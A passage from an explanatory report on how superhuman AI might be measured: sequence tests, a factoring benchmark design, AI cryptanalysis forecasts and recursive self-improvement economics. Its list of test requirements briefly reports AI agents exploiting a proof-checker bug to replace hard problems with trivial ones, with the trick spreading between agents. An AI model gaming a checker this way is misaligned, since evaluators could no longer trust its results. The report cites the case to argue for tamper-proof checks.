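| Fill in every row | 200 | about 2^80 | 280 |
| Compare binary digits | 240 | about 2^15 | 255 |

The first program is better by Kolmogorov's measure because it is shorter, but the second is better by Levin's because its 40 extra bits halve the running time 65 times.

Kt counts an extra bit of program length as much as a doubling of running time because Levin's 1973 search method halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit. The search would finish running the slow program after about 2^280 steps and the fast one after about 2^255. Kt is roughly the logarithm of the time this search needs. It is therefore an upper bound on difficulty, since a solver who recognises the nested triangles can find the answer far sooner.

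### SuperARC

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) tests whether an AI system can write a formula or program that reproduces a given sequence. The idea is that a short program that generates the data captures its pattern, and that running the program further predicts what comes next.

The test needs an estimate of each sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. For short sequences, its designers run a very large number of small Turing machines and count how often each sequence comes out, treating more frequent outputs as simpler. The machines are small enough for their Busy Beaver values to be known, so the designers can tell which ones will never stop. For longer sequences, they use the Block Decomposition Method (BDM), which cuts the sequence into blocks and adds up the blocks' estimated complexities. If a block occurs eight times, they add its complexity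 only once, plus log₂ 8 = 3 bits for the repetition.

The integer sequences come in three levels, from easily recognised patterns to random-looking ones. The binary sequences are either random or "climbers", which are unusually simple for their length as measured by BDM. In one experiment, three models built for forecasting had to predict a binary sequence's last digit. Lag-Llama did best on the climbers, predicting the digit correctly 70% of the time. The other two barely reached 50%, no better than guessing.

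The main score comes from 100 binary sequences:

score = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Here ρ₃ is the share of sequences that the system copies into a print command, ρ₂ is the share for which it lists the positions of the 1s, and ρ₁ is the share for which it gives any other correct formula. Each δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the corresponding answers compress the sequences, according to BDM. A system that copies every sequence can therefore score at most 0.01. The table shows some of the results.

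| System | Other correct formula | Lists positions | Copies | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM and related methods | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0 | 81% | 0 | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0 | 80% | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.007 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.000 |

Of the 28 language models in the full results, 15 got every sequence wrong. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models are far from general intelligence or superintelligence, and that new versions are often worse than old ones. They also conclude that further progress requires combining language models with symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and programs.

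The results do not support such broad conclusions. The test uses BDM to rate the sequences and score the answers, and also ranks it first. The article states that BDM "would achieve perfect scores" and excels "by design", so its 1.000 is not a measurement comparable with the others. The same row also lists AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run.

The scoring formula is also flawed because it gives a copy of a random sequence at most a hundredth of full credit, even though a copy is usually close to the best possible answer.

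The zeros are also suspicious, because copying a short string takes no insight and several older models did it every time. If ChatGPT-5.2 got all 100 sequences wrong, the cause may be the wording of the prompt or the processing of the answers rather than a lack of ability. The researchers deliberately used the simplest possible prompt.

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) objects that SuperARC uses a fixed list of sequences and does not exclude those with several equally good continuations. He also disagrees with how it treats knowledge. The models did much better when the test included integer sequences, which SuperARC's designers attributed to memorisation. They restricted the main score to binary sequences, but Hernández-Orallo considers using shared knowledge a legitimate part of intelligence.

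### A difficulty scale based on a language model

Hernández-Orallo, of the University of Cambridge and the Universitat Politècnica de València, published his own test, C-test ONE, in October 2026. It consists of inverse problems, in which the solver sees a result and has to find what produced it. The solver is given the start of a sequence and must supply the next five terms, which usually means finding the rule behind it. Such problems are easy to set because the examiner starts with a rule and runs it to produce the sequence.

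Each sequence must have only one reasonable continuation. The letters a, b, b, c, c fail this condition because the next letter is c if the nth letter of the alphabet appears n times, but d if a appears once and every later letter twice. The two rules are about equally short, so the examiner has to show more letters or drop the sequence.

An earlier version of the test, from 1998, measured how long a rule was when written as a program for a minimal imaginary computer with no built-in facts about the world. A program for "William I, William II, Henry I" would have to contain the whole list of English monarchs, so the sequence would count as very complex, even though many people could continue it easily. The new test replaces the minimal computer with a language model, so a program can be a phrase such as "the kings and queens of England".

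The language model's own probabilities determine how many bits a phrase takes. A word to which the model gives a probability of 1/8 takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the total for a phrase is the sum over its words or parts of words. The model is given the sequence first, so any hint that the sequence already suggests takes fewer bits.

One of Hernández-Orallo's example sequences, which begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, lists the first letters of the chemical elements. Suppose the hint "chemical elements" takes 20 bits to state and the model needs 1,024 tokens of reasoning to continue the sequence. The difficulty is then 20 + log₂ 1,024 = 30 bits. The sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 needs no hint, so its difficulty depends only on the number of reasoning tokens.

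An examiner who already knows an item's rule can rate its difficulty before anyone has solved it. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash invented rules on themes such as chess openings and the Beaufort wind scale, ran them to produce sequences, and searched for rival rules. A much smaller model, Qwen3-14B, then received each sequence with various hints. The smallest hint that let it produce the next terms set the difficulty. If no hint worked, Hernández-Orallo left the item out.

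Of 151 generated items, 107 gave consistent sequences, 71 of those had no close rival, and Qwen3-14B could certify 51. Hernández-Orallo gave these 51 items to twelve language models, three times each. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. The table shows the difficulty at which a curve fitted to each model's results falls to a success rate of two-thirds and of one-third.

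| Model | Two-thirds correct at | One-third correct at |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 129 bits | 190 bits |
| Claude Opus 5 | 119 bits | 182 bits |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 bits | 171 bits |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69 bits | 105 bits |
| OLMo-2-7B | 8 bits | 10 bits |

The hardest item is rated at 380 bits, so the scale extends 190 bits beyond the point where GPT-5.6 Sol mostly fails. Hernández-Orallo presents this as room to measure future systems, though he calls the range sparse. The size of this range also depends on the reference model. With Phi-4 in place of Qwen3-14B, it shrinks to 9 bits. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, it disappears, because the hardest item is rated at 190 bits and the fitted curve reaches one-third only at 283.

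This test is more carefully designed than SuperARC, and it shows that a weak examiner can set verified problems for a stronger candidate. But it hardly measures long computations. Counting only the hint's bits, without the running time, gives almost the same correlation, −0.78. A thousandfold increase in running time adds ten bits to a rating, and the ratings range from 8 to 380.

Ratings on the scale also can't be compared across different kinds of problem. Suppose an item consisted of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, encrypted with a random 128-bit AES key, and the reference model could carry out the encryption. The hint would have to include the key, which takes 128 bits. Naming the cipher and accounting for the running time would add 40 more, giving the item a rating of 168 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted curve predicts a success rate of a little under half at that level, yet nobody knows a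 feasible way to find the key. A word puzzle with the same rating has clues that lead towards the answer, whereas the cipher's designers tried to remove all such clues.

### Hassabis's "true test" and other proposals

Genewein and colleagues consider the measurement of general superhuman intelligence an unsolved problem. They list several possible approaches:

- AI systems could compete in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, as chess programs do.
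- One AI system could set problems that separate other systems as clearly as possible.
- Systems could compress many kinds of data, as in SuperARC.
- Researchers could measure effects such as economic productivity or the efficient use of resources.

Competition can rank systems without a human standard, but the Go program KataGo's losses to weak opponents show that a high rank doesn't rule out large errors. Open-ended goals such as scientific progress leave more room for improvement, but results come slowly and are hard to compare.

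The report also quotes what Demis Hassabis has called a "true test". He asked whether an AI system with only the information available to Einstein in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. He thought the systems of 2025 could not.

Rediscovering general relativity would be impressive evidence of scientific creativity, which most tests hardly measure. But Einstein did it, so passing would show that a system had matched an exceptional person, not that it had surpassed people in general. The test would also be hard to run fairly, because developers would have to train a model only on text from before the theory, and any later physics that slipped in could give away the answer. Since there is only one general relativity to rediscover, they could not repeat the test with a fresh problem of the same kind.

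12 Grams of Carbon's *Measuring ASI*, a blog essay from February 2026, proposes testing an AI by having it write an exam for people. Human experts must be unable to answer the questions even with all their tools, and the answers must be easy to verify. The blogger later added that the AI must be able to solve the exam without its answer key. Otherwise it could multiply two primes and ask for the factors, which would show only that it had kept the primes secret.

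The author tried the idea on two models. Claude Opus 4.6 responded that it could not reliably answer its own questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro advised against purely mathematical tasks because people can write a script to search every possibility or use existing solvers. It suggested asking people to find a particular 20-word sentence from its initial letters and two numerical totals. Other sentences could meet the same conditions, so this question has the same fault as a, b, b, c, c.

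The objection about scripts and solvers is correct for many puzzles. For example, a short program could answer the question in Claude's exam about the spelling of the first 200 prime numbers. But Gemini's own example was factoring a large RSA number, which no existing program can do at 2,048 bits. A mathematical task is unsuitable only if existing programs can finish it, which examiners can check by running them.

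### Carrying out a computation and avoiding it

A task can also be slow because its answer is long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, and a simple rule gives all of them.

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, for which they asked reasoning models to write out every move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The models solved small stacks, but their accuracy collapsed at around eight to ten disks, even when the prompt included the rule for solving the puzzle. The researchers concluded that such models have a fundamental limit on following exact procedures.

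Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Anthropic's model Claude Opus. The reply argued that the test did not separate reasoning from writing out the moves, because long solutions exceed the models' output limit. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. The reply also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles in Apple's study have no solution.

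If a move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens, the 32,767 moves for 15 disks need some 330,000 tokens, so models couldn't write them all out within the limit of 64,000. But ten disks need only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, so the limit alone doesn't explain why models failed there. They were also unreliable at long, repetitive work. That is a real weakness if they have no tools, but it has little to do with finding shortcuts, because the task is to write out every move and no amount of intelligence can shorten the list.

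A different question about the same puzzle, which disk moves at a given step, does have a shortcut. If the disks are numbered from the smallest, step k moves disk n + 1, where n is the number of times 2 divides k. At step 12, which 2 divides twice, disk 3 moves. With 100 disks, step 10^24 moves disk 25, because 2 divides 10^24 24 times. A program that made every move, at a billion moves a second, would take about 30 million years to reach that step. This question tests whether a system can avoid the computation, but the trick is so well known that a correct answer shows little.

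### What a sound test needs

The weaknesses of these tests suggest what a test of finding shortcuts would need:

- An exact statement of the input and the correct outputs, so that no rival answer is equally good.
- A cheap check by a program that the system cannot alter. Genewein and colleagues describe a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents found a bug in a proof checker that let them replace hard problems with trivial ones, and the trick spread through the group.
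- A measured human baseline, which means running the best existing software on the same hardware. This answers the objection about scripts and solvers.
- Fresh instances, so that memorised answers are useless. CryptanalysisBench, for example, runs each attack against newly chosen secrets.
- A record of all computing power and human help, including the search for the method. Without one, a long search on expensive hardware can look like a clever idea.
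- Graded sizes, because one enormous problem gives only a pass or a fail.
- Publication of failures. If a company tries a thousand problems and reports one success, outsiders cannot judge how capable its system is.

### A factoring test from start to finish

In a comment, a reader of 12 Grams of Carbon asked for the two prime factors of a number described as a 2,048-bit RSA modulus, and suggested that a superintelligence could find them when no current system could. The problem is stated exactly and one multiplication checks the answer, but the proposal lacks most of the other features.

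An organiser can easily add new instances by having a computer choose random primes of equal length, publishing their products and erasing the primes. The primes don't need to be kept because anyone can check an answer by multiplying the proposed factors. Independent observers should watch this process, because an answer obtained from a leaked prime would look the same as one found by factoring.

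A test can use numbers of graded sizes, as the RSA challenge did, but the smallest should be small enough for the number field sieve to factor. The table starts at 512 bits, and its sieve times are estimates based on the sieve's running-time formula and Eric Lu's factorisation of RSA-260. For comparison, the last column shows how the work would grow for an imaginary method that takes n^10 steps to factor an n-bit number. Both work columns are relative to the 512-bit case.

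| Bits | Sieve's work | Sieve's time on one GPU | Work of an n^10 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 1.2 hours | 1 |
| 576 | 11 | 13 hours | 3.2 |
| 640 | 100 | 5 days | 9.3 |
| 704 | 840 | 43 days | 24 |
| 768 | 6,100 | 310 days | 58 |

The human baseline would be the best public sieve software, run on the same machines as the AI's method. At Lu's prices, one number of each size would cost about $30,000 in total. The organiser would record the processor time for each number, all the resources the AI system used to develop its method, and every message from a person. The company would register each attempt in advance and publish the outcome whether or not the attempt succeeded.

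Suppose a system then factored the 512-bit number in two GPU-hours and the 768-bit number in 115. It would have been slower than the sieve at 512 bits but about 65 times faster at 768. More important, its work would have grown 58-fold between those sizes, compared with 6,100-fold for the sieve. Better code or faster chips could not explain the slower growth, because they speed up every size by roughly the same factor.

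If the growth continued, a 2,048-bit number would take about 87,000 GPU-days and cost around $7 million at Lu's prices. Results for five sizes can't prove that it would continue, but the organiser could predict the time for an 832-bit number and then test the prediction. The system's owners could keep the method secret and publish only the factors and the times. A test with a single 2,048-bit number might have missed the discovery, because the system could have run out of time or money before finishing.

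A failure would be much harder to interpret. Perhaps no fast factoring method exists, in which case a superintelligence would fail too. The organiser could add problems for which researchers have found a shortcut but not yet published it, and a system that missed all of those shortcuts would be poor at finding them. But since people found them first, these problems can show only that a system is worse than human experts. To show that it is better, it has to find a shortcut that people have missed, and nobody can guarantee in advance that any problem in the test has one.

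## What the cases imply for forecasts of superintelligence

Without a reliable test of superintelligence, people base their forecasts on existing cases. Some conclude from the attacks of 2026 that AI will soon break the encryption in everyday use. Others take the lack of any announced break as a sign that hardness limits AI. Some also expect hardness to stop AI systems from improving themselves ever faster.

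### Forecasts of broken encryption

The boldest forecast came on 9 September 2026, when a guest commentator at AI Frontiers wrote that AI "appears to have a real shot" at proving every public-key method breakable. Forecasts made after Anthropic published its lattice papers on 30 November were more cautious. The company called its main result "a limited signal that weaknesses in structured lattices could be found in the future", in a statement quoted by The Block. Justin Drake, who works on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called the attack's constants "impractical, even galactic", but added that "history points to large constants melting". He said the Ethereum Foundation now aims to make the network's base layer resistant to quantum computers and AI by mid-2028, earlier than it had planned. None of these forecasts includes a date or a probability for a break.

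The AI Frontiers commentator argues that any mathematical structure regular enough to let two strangers agree on a secret in public may also be regular enough for an eavesdropper to exploit. The real world would then be Impagliazzo's Minicrypt, where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not. The evidence is a series of attacks on public-key schemes. Shor's algorithm would break RSA on a large quantum computer, and SIKE was broken on an ordinary PC. McEliece, the oldest scheme thought to resist quantum computers, had survived for nearly 50 years. In August 2026, researchers who acknowledged help from AI published an attack on it, and preliminary estimates put the computation needed to find a key below NIST's thresholds.

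The commentator also thinks few people have looked for such attacks. The main archive for cryptography papers received about 2,300 submissions in 2025, which suggests a few thousand active researchers, and perhaps a few hundred in any one branch of post-quantum encryption. AI systems could follow up far more leads than they can. Developers can also train these systems on weakened ciphers that gradually get stronger, because a program can check whether an attack recovers the key.

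This is a good argument for expecting more attacks on particular schemes, but a weak one for expecting every scheme to fail. Each attack so far used a feature of one scheme or family, and the attack on HAWK did not carry over to ML-KEM. To show that public-key encryption is impossible, someone would have to prove that every scheme has a polynomial-time attack, including schemes nobody has invented yet. Even that proof might not threaten any key in use, because the attacks could still be too slow to run on keys of practical size.

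Cryptographers give other reasons for calm. Bruce Schneier, quoted in AI Frontiers, can imagine aliens with enough mathematics to break all public-key encryption, but he can't imagine them breaking symmetric ciphers, which he calls "nonlinear muddle". Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI code-breaking has arrived at the best possible time, while many new schemes are still under review. Attacks found now can remove weak candidates before people depend on them. Green makes an exception if AI undermines every hard problem.

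Alarms about encryption have also been unreliable so far. According to Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*, Daniel Simon's claimed quantum algorithm made everyone "freak out for about a week" before a refutation appeared. Simon posted a revised draft on 8 October, but the researchers who refuted the first draft have not withdrawn their proof.

### What people would lose

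Symmetric ciphers, hash functions and digital signatures would still work in Minicrypt, so companies could sign software updates and cryptocurrencies could operate. But two people who had never met could no longer use a messaging app such as Signal without either trusting the company that runs it or first exchanging a key some other way, for example by scanning a code on each other's phones.

Two strangers could still get a small advantage over an eavesdropper by using a method Ralph Merkle devised in 1974. One sends n small puzzles, each of which takes about n steps to solve and contains a label and a key. The other solves one at random and announces its label, so both now know the key. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle has that label and may have to solve all of them, which takes about n² steps. A billion puzzles of 32 bytes each would fill 32 gigabytes, but an eavesdropper who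 could do 10^21 steps a second would finish the 10^18 steps in a thousandth of a second. To keep that eavesdropper busy for 40 years, the strangers would have to send about 36 million gigabytes for every new key.

Meeting in person isn't practical for every website, so AI Frontiers expects people to rely on a trusted intermediary. Each user would share a secret key with this service in advance, probably on a physical card like a phone's SIM card. Whenever the user visited a website, the intermediary would send them both a new key.

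The intermediary could then read everything its users sent, or forge messages from them, and a government could order it to do either. In the 1990s the US government proposed something similar with the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls using secret keys that the government would hold. The proposal failed partly because people could use public-key encryption instead, which would not be possible in Minicrypt.

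Splitting the job among five providers in different countries would reduce this danger. In a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a random parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each provider holds one other point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola, but with the right kind of arithmetic, two points reveal nothing about the key. No single government could therefore obtain the key by ordering one provider to cooperate. Users would still have to trust that no three providers would collude.

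### What the usual hedges assume

A hybrid scheme runs two public-key methods and mixes their results into one key, so an attacker has to break both. A common hybrid pairs the lattice-based ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method. But Anthropic's lattice algorithm needs a quantum computer, and a machine that could run it could also break elliptic curves with a version of Shor's algorithm. The elliptic-curve method therefore protects only against lattice attacks that run on ordinary computers. To guard against quantum shortcuts too, a hybrid needs two post-quantum methods based on different hard problems.

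Combining two encryption methods helps most if they are unlikely to fail together. If each has a 10% chance of failing within 20 years and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. But if there is a 5% chance that a single discovery breaks both in that time, the chance that both fail is at least 5%. If public-key encryption is impossible, no combination of public-key methods would be safe in the long run.

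Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, wrote before the November papers that hybrid key exchange had been a reasonable hedge and fairly easy to build. For signatures, he rejects hybrids and would move straight to ML-DSA, because a draft standard has 18 types of combined key and he thinks working out how to use them would waste precious time. This makes sense if a quantum computer is likely to arrive sooner than a shortcut for lattices. Encryption and signatures also carry different risks, because an attacker can store encrypted messages today and read them decades later, while a forger usually has to act while people still trust the key.

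Making algorithms easy to replace helps only if someone announces the break, a safe replacement exists, and there is enough time to install it. AI Frontiers cites a NIST estimate that new algorithms have taken 10 to 20 years to come into general use. If a practical attack appeared every five years and each replacement took fifteen, many systems would always be using broken encryption. Replacing an algorithm also doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded.

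Diverse foundations don't protect against every kind of flaw either. According to the cr.yp.to blog, ML-KEM's designers call the theorem linking its security to Module-LWE a "non-tight reduction", so breaking ML-KEM could take much less work than solving Module-LWE. For example, if solving Module-LWE takes 2^130 steps and the proof loses a factor of 2^30, the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least about 2^100 steps. An AI system might therefore find a shortcut for ML-KEM without finding one for lattice problems, much as Mythos 5 broke KINDI through an error in its designers' proof.

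### What the absence of a public break shows

A failed search for a shortcut is stronger evidence that none exists the more likely it is that the search would have found one, and that the public would have heard about it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a practical method for factoring RSA keys exists. Out of 1,000 equally likely possibilities, 200 include such a method.

Suppose a company searches for the shortcut, with a 30% chance of finding it if it exists and a 50% chance of publishing a success. Of the 200 cases in 1,000 where the shortcut exists, the company would find it in 60 and announce it in 30. If it announces nothing, 970 cases remain, and the shortcut exists in 170 of them. The probability that it exists therefore falls only from 20% to 17.5%. The table shows how this result changes with other assumptions.

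| Chance of finding an existing shortcut | Chance of publishing it | Probability of a shortcut after hearing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 17.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 18.5% |
| 5% | 90% | 19.3% |

A searcher's silence is strong evidence that no shortcut exists only if the searcher would be likely both to find one that existed and to disclose it. If a very capable searcher would probably keep a success secret, its silence is hardly better evidence than a weak searcher's failure.

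Some discoveries in cryptography have stayed secret for more than a decade. Clifford Cocks invented a form of RSA at the British intelligence agency GCHQ in 1973, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. IBM researchers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, in 1974, but it became public only around 1990, after other researchers rediscovered it. AI Frontiers warns that if an AI company broke public-key encryption, the government might swear the company to secrecy.

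According to The Block, Anthropic published its lattice results after giving drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government. But those results had no practical consequences. A working attack would be far more useful to an intelligence agency and far more dangerous to publish, so the lack of a published attack is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be for a theoretical result.

The chance of finding a shortcut is also hard to estimate. In CryptanalysisBench, Mythos 5 broke 96% of the designs with known practical attacks, but this is little evidence of how likely it is to find shortcuts that experts have missed for decades.

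With the 30% and 50% chances from the first example, ten independent searches without a public success would reduce the probability of a shortcut from 20% to 4.7%. But searches by similar AI models aren't independent. Suppose these models can't find half of the possible shortcuts, and each search has a 60% chance of finding one of the others. The average chance of success is still 30%, but ten searches without a public success now reduce the probability only to 11.4%, and even an unlimited number would not reduce it below 11.1%.

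The failures of current AI systems are even weaker evidence of what a superintelligence could do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a shortcut exists. If it does, a current model has a 5% chance of finding it and a superintelligence would have a 90% chance. Before the current model tries, the probability that a superintelligence would find a shortcut is 90% of 20%, or 18%. If a success by the current model would be published nine times in ten and nobody hears of one, this probability falls only to 17.3%.

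### Algorithmic efficiency and an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems, which speed up the research further. Computational hardness doesn't necessarily prevent this, because better algorithms can substitute for chips when training takes enormous amounts of computation and the chip supply grows at a limited rate. If algorithmic efficiency triples, a company can train the same model with a third of the computation, or use its existing chips as if it had three times as many.

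*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year on average. AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%, a small example of AI contributing to such gains.

Estimates of the current rate of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures from work led by Hans Gundlach, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate of about sixfold from a December 2025 paper that Ho and others wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. Some estimates cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while others include later training. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress indirectly,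 as the improvement that extra computation doesn't explain, and AI companies have published little about the computation used for models released since 2024.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even with fixed numbers of researchers and chips. Leaving aside the business revenue that pays for more chips, their condition is

return to research × research gained from better AI × ability gained from efficiency > 1

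The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so this term is 1. They measure ability on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On this scale the third term is about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The condition therefore holds if each extra point raises research productivity by more than about 15%. At that threshold, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to 1% more research, which eventually produces another 1% gain in efficiency.

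Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point actually raises productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is roughly what 16 successive gains of 9% would produce. Reaching the threshold would require about a tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is too high, but that the effect of each point is growing. They therefore conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, but could become so soon.

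This conclusion depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. The last column of the table shows the result of the same formula for each estimate, with research effort still tripling every year.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Gain over five years | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach 2025, pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 8-fold | 42% |
| Gundlach 2025, pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 98-fold | 18% |
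| Ho 2024, pretraining | 3-fold | 240-fold | 15% |
| Whitfill 2025, all stages | 3.5-fold | 530-fold | 13% |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 6-fold | 7,800-fold | 9% |
| Ho 2026, all stages | 10-fold | 100,000-fold | 7% |

With the two highest estimates, a 9% gain per point would be about enough or more than enough. This doesn't show that an explosion has begun, because the 9% is probably too high and research effort may have grown more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI models for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew more than threefold, the return to research would be lower and the threshold higher. The data are too poor to show whether progress is above or below the threshold.

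### Why acceleration might stop

Acceleration could also begin and then end. Suppose training consists of two processes that take equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, total efficiency would only double. Some components can also improve only a little. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so progress might come in spurts that end when the remaining work is harder to check.

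New algorithms may also need more hardware to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case in which ability equals training computation multiplied by either training computation or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. If both are 10, ability is 100, and raising efficiency to 1,000 leaves it at 100 unless computation also grows. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies were building larger models, and AI systems with fixed hardware might look for different ones.

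Research also needs computation for experiments. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. An AI system that had ideas a thousand times faster would still have to wait for the results of its experiments.

Ideas may become harder to find as well. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this as "frontier hardness", the fall in research productivity as AI becomes more capable. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They argue that AI could offset such a decline quickly. If hardware, spending and algorithms together multiply effective computing power tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many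 AIs as researchers after little more than a year. But adding researchers doesn't speed up physical experiments or chip factories.

All these limits concern economics, engineering and the supply of good ideas. They could stop an intelligence explosion even if every hard computation had a shortcut, and they don't follow from P ≠ NP or any other conjecture about hardness.

### Does any theorem limit learning?

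Complexity theory has some results about learning. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ron Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a neural network with just three units can fit a given set of examples. Companies nevertheless train networks with billions of adjustable numbers, because they don't need a perfect fit and real data are not worst cases. Genewein and colleagues say that such limits apply to a superintelligence but "may be quite vacuous" in practice. A more useful theorem would also have to rule out good approximations. Such results exist for data with a hidden cryptographic key, assuming one-way functions exist, but not for learning language or doing AI research.

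The best-known limit on how much data a learner needs comes from Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. A simple version predicts each digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s by a weighted vote of all possible programs, where a program of L bits has weight 1/2^L. The method removes every program that predicts a digit wrongly, so each time the vote is wrong, the total weight falls by at least half. The total starts at no more than 1. If a K-bit program generates the sequence, that program is never removed, so the total never falls below 1/2^K. The method therefore makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence is.

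No learner can do much better than Solomonoff induction on every sequence. If the first K digits are coin tosses, any method gets about half of them wrong. But Solomonoff induction can't run on any computer, because it requires knowing which programs eventually stop. It also limits only how much data a learner needs, not how quickly a practical learner could use those data.

No known theorem gives a useful minimum for the computation needed to train a capable AI system. OpenAI's claimed lower bound for matrix multiplication comes closest, since training consists largely of multiplying matrices. But the bound applies to exact products of very large matrices, and a better learning method could use fewer, smaller or approximate products. Physical limits on energy and heat restrict how many operations a computer can perform, but not how much a system can learn from each operation.

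No one knows how far current methods are from the best possible, but a rough comparison with people suggests that much more data-efficient learning is possible. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, whereas Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or 150,000 times as many. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because children also learn from their other senses and inherit the results of evolution, while language models absorb far more facts.

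The 700-fold improvement in computational efficiency since 2019 shows that the methods used for GPT-2 were at least 700 times less efficient than the best possible ones. Researchers can't calculate a similar figure for the methods of 2026 until they find better ones.
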